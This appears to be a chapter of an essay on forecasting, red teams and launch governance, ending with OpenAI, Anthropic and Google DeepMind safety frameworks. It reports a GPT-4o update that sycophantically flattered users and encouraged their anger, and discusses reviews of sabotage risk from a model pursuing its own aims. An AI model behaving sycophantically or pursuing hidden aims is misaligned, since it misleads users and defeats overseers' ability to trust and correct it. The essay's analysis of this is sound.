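A third forecast came from TEPCO, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary estimated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 meters, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022). The tsunami that wrecked the plant on March 11, 2011 was up to about 15 meters high. The estimate was close partly by luck, since the engineers had assumed a considerably smaller earthquake than the one that came. They also calculated a worst case without saying how likely it was, so nobody could give the estimate a Brier score or weigh it against the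 price of a sea wall.

### What leaders did with them

At least one case at Google comes close to meeting the test for a successful challenge. For six quarters in a row, the company failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and each time traders had bet heavily that it would fail. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, a senior executive told a company-wide meeting about this and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". By then, management had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and it made the hire that quarter. However, the traders had only predicted failure and hadn't recommended anything.

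Elsewhere, executives closed or restricted the prediction market itself. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management had this done after traders predicted trouble with a project. One of the projects became a debacle that the two economists thought most readers would have heard of, though they could not name it. They suggested several motives. A chief executive who expects a project to disappoint may not want anyone to measure its prospects early. Management may already know about the trouble and want to keep it from most of the staff, because optimistic employees work harder. At a listed company, a price that predicts failure can also be inside information, which would oblige the company either to restrict its employees' share trading or to tell investors.

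Google avoided the last problem by leaving out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. As a result, the markets produced no forecasts on some of the company's most important questions. An AI company would be similarly tempted to leave out a forecast that its flagship model will cross a capability threshold, since it could move the company's valuation and would be very awkward if leaked.

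Nobody knows how often the markets changed a decision. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to find out by choosing at random which Google goals got a market, but there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the claim that the markets worked well, pointing out that the companies had discontinued them (relayed in Information Transfer Economics, 2015). That is a fair point about use, but it doesn't count against the markets' accuracy, and companies drop tools for many reasons, including loss of interest and the departure of the people who ran them. Koch was still running its markets in 2013, and Google later started a new one, as *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) noted. Governments have also closed foresight offices.

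Exxon's internal forecasts survived, but the company told the public something else. In a statement carried by PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties, attacking climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable. ExxonMobil has answered that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The comparison of projections with temperatures is strong evidence that the company's scientists were right, and it makes Exxon's public doubts hard to defend. It is weaker evidence about what happened inside the company, because accurate projections don't show whether the scientists recommended any action. The case shows that an AI company couldforecast honestly in private and mislead the public for years if no one else had the forecast.

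TEPCO's executives knew of the estimate and did not reject it. The subsidiary had based it on a long-term earthquake assessment that a government body published in 2002. In June 2008 staff took the 15.7-meter figure to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear business. In July Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the matter before the company built anything, and his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, also learned of the estimate. The study was unfinished when the tsunami struck more than two and a half years later. TEPCO had given the figure to the nuclear regulator four days before the tsunami.

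The executives had some reason to ask for a second opinion, since experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment and a sea wall would have been slow and expensive to build. But they left the plant unchanged while they waited. If the yearly chance of such a wave was 1%, for example, a three-year wait carried a risk of about 3%. Making the rooms that held the emergency power equipment watertight would have been much cheaper than a wall, and TEPCO could have done it while the engineers argued. It also set no date after which it would act on the estimate unless the engineers had disproved it.

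Japanese judges have since disagreed about what the executives owed the public. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of professional negligence, holding that they could not have foreseen such a huge tsunami (Mellor 2022, in Fortune). In 2022, in a separate suit by shareholders, the same court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, then some $97 billion. Nuclear Engineering International called this probably the largest damages award ever by a Japanese court. According to The Asahi Shimbun, the judges found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" and took a similar view of the 2008 estimate. They held that a nuclear operator must guard against even an unlikely disaster.

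Both cases have so far gone the executives' way. In March 2025 Japan's top court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final; the third defendant had died (AFP, *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised*, 2025). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court threw out the damages, again on the ground that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. One of their lawyers told Newsday that the decision means nobody can be liable for neglecting safety, since earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict.

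An AI executive who commissions another round of tests could take comfort from the later rulings. A judge deciding whether a disaster was foreseeable considers how good the science was at the time, and a forecast of something that has never happened will nearly always look doubtful by that standard. The cost-and-loss calculation sets a much lower standard, because it can be right to pay for protection against something that will probably never happen.

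The oil company Shell is the usual example of leaders who listened. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, presented executives with scenarios, detailed accounts of different ways the future could go. In some, oil producers restricted supply and prices jumped. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and began an embargo, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Admirers say Shell reacted faster than its rivals and rose from one of the weakest big oil companies to one of the strongest.

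Wack told the story in two 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. The first scenarios did little for Shell's managers because they mostly laid out uncertainties the managers already knew about. Wack's group then tried to learn what the executives took for granted and wrote scenarios that challenged those assumptions. This fits the theory that advisers communicate more effectively when they understand the decision-maker, and it suggests that a safety team should find out what its executives believe before writing a report for them.

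Shell is weak evidence that forecasting improves decisions, though. The planners didn't attach probabilities to their scenarios, so nobody can score them, and if a group writes several different futures, one will often resemble what happens. Much of the story comes from the planners. Peter Schwartz, who did a lot to spread the story, ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s and then helped found a consulting firm that sold the method. Nobody can say how Shell would have done without the scenarios, and it differed from its rivals in other ways. The planners did keep top management's attention for a long time, unlike the people who ran the four closed prediction markets.

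### Forecasts at AI companies

AI companies' safety frameworks call for forecasts but are often vague about the method. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, staff were to make "informal forecasts" of whether more training would raise a model's test results before the next full round of testing. European rules now also call for forecasts. An informal forecast is better than none, but nobody can tell later whether it was any good unless someone writes down a probability and a date.

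In one case a forecast can now trigger a threshold by itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the test for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Including "expects" is valuable because the company can act before the speed-up happens, but people can interpret the word differently. A forecasting team that puts the chance at 60% would expect the speed-up, while an executive who puts it at 40% could honestly say they don't.

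People also disagree about whether Anthropic has already reached the threshold. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had passed an early warning threshold by then. Outsiders can't easily judge between these views, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A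 threshold like this fails the first requirement for a good forecasting question, since capable people with full access to the same facts can disagree on the answer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organize the June 2024 open letter, is the best-known person to have forecast AI progress from inside a leading lab. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, with forecasting as part of the job, and by 2024 he saw a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. He told The New York Times that June that he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety" by putting more time and resources into guarding against risks. He said Altman seemed to agree, but not much changed. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, telling colleagues he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability.

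If the account is accurate, the company's top leadership heard the warning, but it had little effect. The account comes from only one side, though, and it is hard to check whether a company has met a request to "pivot to safety". An executive can sincerely agree with the request, make a few changes and believe they have met it. A general forecast about AGI also doesn't specify what the company should do next. Kokotajlo might have had no more success with a narrower request, such as a stated share of computing power by a stated date, but it would at least have been clear that the company had refused.

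A dispute over OpenAI's economic research was more about publication than internal advice. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025. By December, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), OpenAI was facing accusations that it censored findings to play down AI's economic harms. The original WIRED report, as summarized by Particle News, cited four people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing studies of AI's economic downsides. At least two members of the research team had resigned, and Cunningham had warned colleagues that the team was leaning toward advocacy.

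OpenAI replied that its economic research had expanded under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and remained rigorous. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but should also build solutions. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* quotes a message in which Kwon wrote that, as the firm putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He is partly right, since a company that can fix a problem should do more than describe it. But a finding about lost jobs is useful to the public whether or not OpenAI has a remedy ready, and requiring a solution for every problem would delay the worst findings the most.

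The team reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whose job includes the company's relations with governments, so even careful editing there would look suspicious. Fortune (2024) recalled an earlier quarrel of this kind, in which Altman berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticized the company. As with Exxon, the complaint is about what the company let other people know. None of this proves that findings were kept from executives, who may have read them all.

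Within seven weeks of each other, Google DeepMind's safety report and its chief's public remarks gave different impressions of whether AI was accelerating AI R&D. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the evidence was that Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

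*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29, 2026) covered an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

Both statements can be true. Suppose human work alone used to raise the index 10 points a year, but the remaining problems are harder and people could now manage only 6. If AI supplies the other 4, it is a major factor in the gains even though the index still rises 10 points a year. Automating parts of the work can also have little effect on the total. If AI makes a tenth of a project ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the whole project speeds up by only about 10%. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind, since the lab released further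 Gemini 4 models in the fall.

The two statements are harder to reconcile as explanations of Argon. In October Google attributed the model's above-trend score to computing power and organization, and if Kavukcuoglu's "major factor" covers Argon too, the company has given two different causes for the same result. Each statement also suited its audience. Reporting a large speed-up in a safety document would invite demands for stronger safeguards, while reporting it in an interview is good publicity, particularly for someone who had recently taken over a lab that analysts at SemiAnalysis no longer considered at the frontier.

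Neither motive shows that anyone was insincere. A steady index can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how fast the lab would have moved without AI. Google could learn more by having some randomly chosen research teams work for a month without its newest models. Before the results came in, the safety staff and Kavukcuoglu could each write down how much slower they expected those teams to be.

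## Red teams and assigned critics

An executive can only compare forecasts if somebody is willing to disagree, and many employees keep their disagreements to themselves. One remedy is to make criticism part of somebody's job. For centuries, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. Companies and governments use red teams, whose members should have less to fear than employees who criticize unasked, because leadership requested the criticism.

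### How to set one up

Micah Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for a book on red teaming and described the main lessons in *Red Team*, a public Council on Foreign Relations conversation. His first requirement is support from the boss, without which a red team gets no resources, access or readers. Sponsor dependence is again a problem here, because a boss who can protect a red team can also cut off its resources.

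Leaders can weaken a red team from the start by giving it a narrow mandate. Zenko finds that it is easier to red-team an enemy than one's own institution, and easier to ask how an attacker could get in than whether the strategy makes sense. An AI company could have a red team that attacks a model's safeguards every day but has no mandate to question the launch date.

The team also needs access to the real plan and the people working on it. A Marine told Zenko that his red team had been put in a separate building, like children at the kids' table, and few people listened to it. But a team that works too closely with the planners starts to think like them. Zenko prefers internal teams whose members serve for a short time and then return to other work. Britain's Ministry of Defence has an internal team that chooses its own projects, publishes without clearing its reports with other departments,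 and turns away officials who won't use the results. Its head said his best member ever was a 20-year-old American student working there for the summer. She didn't know anyone's rank and had no career there to protect, and her objections led senior officials to change part of a defense policy paper. Someone on loan from another department is easier to pressure, because they still have a boss to go back to.

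A red team that arrives after the plan is finished can do little except annoy people. Red teamers call this being a seagull, because the bird makes a mess and flies away. A red team is more helpful if it meets the planners early, finds out what they can still change, and later gives them a short list of fixes in order of importance.

Finally, the report has to reach someone who can act on it. After the Lockerbie airliner bombing of 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a red team to test airport security. By the mid-1990s the team was smuggling forbidden items past screeners almost everywhere it tried, and it reported this up the chain of command. The agency could send an airline a letter or impose a small fine, which arbitration then cut to almost nothing, so airlines had little reason to fix what the team found. The team's leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower after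 the attacks of September 11, 2001. Zenko doesn't claim that acting on the findings would have prevented the attacks.

### Experiments on assigned criticism

To compare ways of building criticism into a decision, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave small groups of business students a company's strategic problem and one of three methods for solving it. In devil's advocacy, half the group wrote recommendations and listed the assumptions behind them. The other half attacked both, and the first half revised them until everyone could accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also had to build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. In the third method, consensus, the group talked freely until it agreed.

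Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. An executive might therefore drop even a critic who is improving decisions.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found, in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, that groups with built-in conflict produced significantly better work than their average member would have produced alone, while consensus groups did not. Free discussion seems to waste some of what the members know.

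Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an "expert" approach, in which the decision-maker receives a recommendation with no criticism attached, as an executive might receive a proposal to launch a model. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, while the results for dialectical inquiry were more mixed. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarized past research as favoring both techniques. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business simulation, and dialectical inquiry beat both devil's advocacy and consensus. Participants who used dialectical inquiry were also the most satisfied, contrary to the earlier experiments. The evidence that structured criticism beats none is fairly good, but it doesn't settle which structure is best.

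In all these studies the critics were playing an assigned role. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared role-played dissent with sincere dissent. Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others had a devil's advocate, whose true opinion matched the assigned argument, contradicted it or was unknown to the group. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the argument. Apparently people think less hard about an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

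Listeners have some reason to discount an assigned critic's objections. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in five is dangerous, and that the critic's job is to object to every launch. The chance of danger is still one in five after the objection, so listeners can learn only from the critic's arguments, which they have to check for themselves. If a sincere critic objects only to some launches, an objection gives listeners a reason to start checking. This supports Che and Kartik's advice to hire someone who actually expects different facts.

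Experiments with student groups can show whether a method helps people reason about a problem when little is at stake, but not whether an executive will give up a launch date because of a subordinate's argument. The students had no boss in the room and no bonus that depended on the plan, and they could forget the disagreement the next day. The researchers measured the quality of written recommendations, but a safety team also needs leadership to adopt its recommendations.

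Experiments with managers remove only some of these doubts. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and structured conflict again did better than consensus. These managers had business experience, but in a laboratory a critic had little to fear from the person criticized. People who reach the top may also differ from everyone else. Zenko cites a long-running survey in which US Army colonels about to become generals were less open to new ideas than Americans overall. A Marine lieutenant colonel also told him that he had won every promotion by anticipating what his boss wanted and doing it before being asked, which is how Prendergast's yes-men get ahead.

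### A war game and a raid

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a war game that cost the US military about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, which represented a hostile Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the American side could not intercept them, then attacked its fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. The referees counted 16 ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

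The organizers refloated the fleet and restarted the game. They told Van Riper's side to switch on air-defense radars where the Americans could destroy them, and barred it from firing on some of the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command in protest. In their own report, the organizers later acknowledged that they had constrained his side so much that the ending was scripted, which ensured an American victory.

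Restarting the game made sense because thousands of troops had live exercises scheduled around it and would have learned little by going home early. An AI company whose red team breaks a safeguard on the first morning should likewise patch it and continue testing. The mistake was to constrain the second round and then treat it as evidence that the military's new ideas worked. Council on Foreign Relations teaching notes for Zenko's book list the game among failures or misapplications of red teams.

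The same notes list the work before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a success. The CIA had found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where it thought he might be living, but nobody had positively identified him. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates that President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there as high as 95%, the agency's deputy director for intelligence said 60%, and most people were at about 80%. A red team gave the lowest estimate, 30% or 40% depending on the account.

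In CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, William McRaven, the admiral who planned the raid, recalled that Obama had asked Michael Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, to red-team the CIA's case. At a meeting in the last week of April, Leiter put the chance between 60% and 40%. When McRaven heard the lower number, he assumed the mission was off, but Obama ordered it within days.

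Friedman and Zeckhauser show how Obama could have combined the estimates. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the best single estimate is their average, 69%. Without the red team's 40%, the average would be 78%. Obama settled on about 50%, lower than both averages. The researchers think he gave the low estimates too much weight, and they note that people often say fifty-fifty when a question is complicated.

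The red team may therefore have lowered the president's confidence considerably, but it didn't stop the raid. Since he was willing to go ahead at 50%, the critics would have had to push his estimate lower still to change his decision. Leiter doesn't seem to have meant his 40% as an argument against the raid. According to a Bob Woodward report quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011), he called it "38 percent better than we have ever had before". The red team didn't meet the test for a successful challenge, because it gave a probability but no contrary recommendation. It did make Obama aware of the doubts before he decided.

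Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the red team's estimate deserved less weight because its members had orders to be skeptical. They are right if the members were making the strongest case they could against the CIA. But according to McRaven, the members were asked to review the intelligence, and a fresh reviewer's honest opinion might deserve as much weight as that of the team leader, whom some colleagues suspected of seeing what he hoped to see. To avoid this confusion, a red team should report the strongest case against the plan separately from the probability its members believe.

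The two researchers also suggest telling a decision-maker how far an estimate might move if more evidence came in. CIA director Leon Panetta had said that the agency was unlikely to learn much more soon. McRaven expected summer heat to ground the helicopters for about four months if the raid did not happen by mid-May. Waiting therefore risked a long delay with little prospect of a better estimate.

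A red team can also make leaders more confident in a plan. When US officials had intelligence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, they asked analysts to find another explanation. The best alternative the analysts could find was that Syria had built a fake reactor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. Officials reasonably took comfort from that, because the analysts had looked hard for a flaw and were free to report one.

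### The GPT-4o launch

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of the decision. The testers were experienced staff who talked to each new model before launch, in what the company called "vibe checks". They were not a red team, which OpenAI used for frontier models and risky new products.

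The testers had noticed sycophancy, a tendency to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger. Nobody called it that during testing, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The testers who objected were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but it had not made their work part of its launch checks.

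The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small sample of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' unfavorable impressions, but decided to launch it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company wrote that launching had been "the wrong call".

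The decision is easier to criticize in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects pointed out that models often feel odd during development and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to consider. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about every update, the feeling would have been little help in identifying a bad one.

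But the user trial was a particularly poor reason to dismiss this warning, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose 80% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones would please users in a short trial. A good result would then be slight evidence of sycophancy. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Many favorable measurements don't help much if the same fault improves several of them.

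OpenAI's leadership heard the testers' warning before the launch but launched the model anyway, and reversed course only after seeing how it behaved with the public. The testers had more effect on the rules for later launches. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

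The new rules are real concessions, since blocking a popular update costs money. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether a tester's unease was serious enough, so the rules don't give testers the power to hold an update. OpenAI could also score testers' predictions of user complaints and learn, over a few dozen updates, which testers to trust when they say something feels "off".

### Anthropic's reviews of its own reports

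Anthropic has gone further by publishing a critique from inside the company. Its pilot report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the danger that its model Claude Opus 4 would pursue aims of its own and contribute to a catastrophe. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report. Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the reviewers had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and reanalyzed many of the results. They disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low, as did METR.

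The report's authors wrote that they largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They were sensible to publish without waiting, because reviewers who must reach agreement with the authors before publication can end up dropping their sharpest criticisms to get it.

However, the pilot was an easy test of the process. Opus 4 had been on sale for months, and Anthropic had already determined that it was below the capability threshold that would have required such a report. An objection from the reviewers would not have forced anyone to give up a launch. Anthropic called the exercise a trial of a "potential future accountability process".

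The reports matter more now because, as Anthropic explained in its policy updates, it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it published a report for Claude Opus 4.6. The Stress-Testing Team reviewed this one too, and Anthropic gave the team, and technical staff more broadly, the passages it had withheld from the public. The access was good, but the timing was worse, because Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch. If the review also came after launch, it could not have delayed the release, though it could have influenced the next model.

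Anthropic has not reported a case in which its internal reviewers reversed a conclusion. It did raise its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, but it attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and to its own uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". For its risk report, Anthropic also commissioned a review from one of its own models, Mythos 5, and let it read internal messages, documents and code. Unlike an employee, the model cannot lose a salary, but Anthropic controls its training, so it also depends on the company it is reviewing.

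Reviewers might repeatedly agree with a report because the risk really was low, because they had learned which objections were welcome, or because they had persuaded the writers to correct the draft before anyone outside saw it. Anthropic could help outsiders distinguish between these explanations by publishing the risk rating from the draft its reviewers first received alongside the final rating.

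## Capability thresholds and who takes the final decision

Forecasters, red teams and internal reviewers have more influence when leadership has already promised what it will do if they are right. Capability thresholds are promises of this kind. If a company has committed to one, a team that wants to delay a launch only has to show that the model has crossed it, rather than persuade executives both that the model is dangerous and that the danger justifies waiting.

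### Why it helps to fix the line early

In the earlier example, a delay cost $50 million and a breach $400 million, so delay was worthwhile if the chance of a breach was above 12.5%. Suppose the team now reports 20%. An executive who wants to launch can accept that figure and dispute the others. For example, the executive might argue that delay will cost $100 million because a rival is about to release a similar model. That would raise the threshold to 25%. The executive may be right, but anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the estimate can set it just above the estimate. If leadership wrote down 12.5% in January, an executive who wants 25% in June has to ask for a change to the rule, and colleagues will notice. Agreement is also easier in January, when nobody knows whose launch the rule will delay.

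A company also needs to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive. If the team sees a 30% chance that a model has crossed the line, a company that acts only when crossing is more likely than not will ship it, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5% will wait. For a safety team, this burden of proof can matter more than exactly where the line is. OpenAI applied the stricter standard to Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. But in its governance framework, OpenAI describes this as something it has done "out of an abundance of caution", so it hasn't committed to doing it again.

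Astra also shows that people can argue about whether a model has met an existing threshold. One way for a model to be Critical is to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, staff gave Astra a goal and ordinary research tools, then only supervised. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security company, recorded many successful attacks but none on fully hardened targets. An executive hoping to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's results and argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI still rated Astra Critical. Technical staff have an advantage in such arguments because they ran the tests.

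Whoever chooses the tests can also make a threshold easier or harder to reach without changing its wording. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three new tests and reported in the same document that Astra had scored below the pass mark on each. It chose the marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called them preliminary. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the mark for High, because models may now be too good at them for the scores to be informative. Such problems are normal in a young science, and OpenAI had been working on the replacements before it started testing Astra. Still, a skeptic would find the results more convincing if the company had published the pass marks before it had the scores.

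### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of leaders from across the company. Staff send it a report on a model's capabilities, and it either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on safeguards, covering the ways severe harm could still happen, how well each protection works and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

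The group approves the company's threat models and makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. It sends its launch recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the launch decision and accepts any remaining risk.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so a member who wants to stay must remain acceptable to the people they advise. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one appointee can overrule the rest.

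Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, which would give it a veto it didn't have to justify. But a deadline would have prevented that too, and the current rule doesn't require leadership to wait at all. Leadership could, for example, have promised to wait five working days for a recommendation and to record its reasons if it went ahead without one.

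OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither a hold nor a veto, as defined earlier. The board can reverse leadership's decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But directors can reverse only the decisions they know about, and although the committee gets "visibility into processes", the framework doesn't require anyone to tell it when leadership has rejected the group's advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning on major launches, but it could do so without mentioning that the group disagreed.

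### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment on thresholds and safeguards. The officer is a senior employee whose job is to see that the company follows the policy, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024. Changes to the policy required the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no shares in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

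An officer who shares in the decision has more power than an adviser whom the chief executive can ignore. But an officer who is also a founder is likely to see most questions as the chief executive does, and has a lot of money in the company. Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests that the two will communicate well, but it gives less reason to expect that one will often stop the other.

Anthropic adopted Version 3 in February 2026. It relies heavily on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the models the company has deployed. Since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers help the Trust stay informed, but Anthropic's public log of changes lists no power for it to stop a launch. Employees who think the company has broken the policy can use a separate reporting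 procedure.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff respond to an early-warning test result by preparing a plan, which internal councils review and approve. One is the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. In September 2025 the company extended its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptable, beyond public launches to some large-scale internal uses of its models. A council's approval is stronger than advice, at least on paper. But the councils are part of Google's own management, and the framework has no rule for cases where a council refuses approval and a more senior executive insists on going ahead.

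| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (version 2.2, 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the advisers | Chief executive or delegate | Management | Management |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test models and safeguards | Staff who write the response plan and safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
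| Who may bypass the advisers | Chief executive or delegate | No separate committee to bypass | No stated rule |
| Who may rewrite the rule | Chief executive or delegate, after the group's recommendation; the board may reverse | Board, after consulting the Trust | Google |

At all three companies, management chooses its own advisers. Anthropic's arrangement differs most in the last row, because the executives who apply the rule could not change it without the board.

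### Rewriting the rule

A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can break its commitment or amend it, and amending it is less embarrassing. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive decides whether to adopt them, as with other decisions under the framework. The person the thresholds are meant to constrain can therefore change them, unless the board intervenes.

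OpenAI has stricter rules for amending its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document for Californian and European regulators. The legal department oversees changes, and the company must present important ones to the board's safety committee and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. The public can still learn of a change a month after it takes effect. The framework's highest hacking tier has the same definition as the Critical threshold, but only the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level. The company's strongest promise is therefore in the document that it can change more easily.

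In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. OpenAI has since brought back harmful manipulation as a category in its Frontier Governance Framework, although it calls its approach exploratory. An employee who thought the company was wrong to drop the subject can now at least cite that legal document.

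Anthropic's early amendments were smaller. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it reported four shortcomings. One round of tests was three days late under a rule that required testing every three months. The company had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests to establish a promised safety margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully more dangerous, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But in three of the four cases it changed the policy, for example by extending the testing interval to six months. The longer interval was probably sensible, since rushing makes tests worse, but it also meant that staff could no longer cite the policy to object to a five-month gap.

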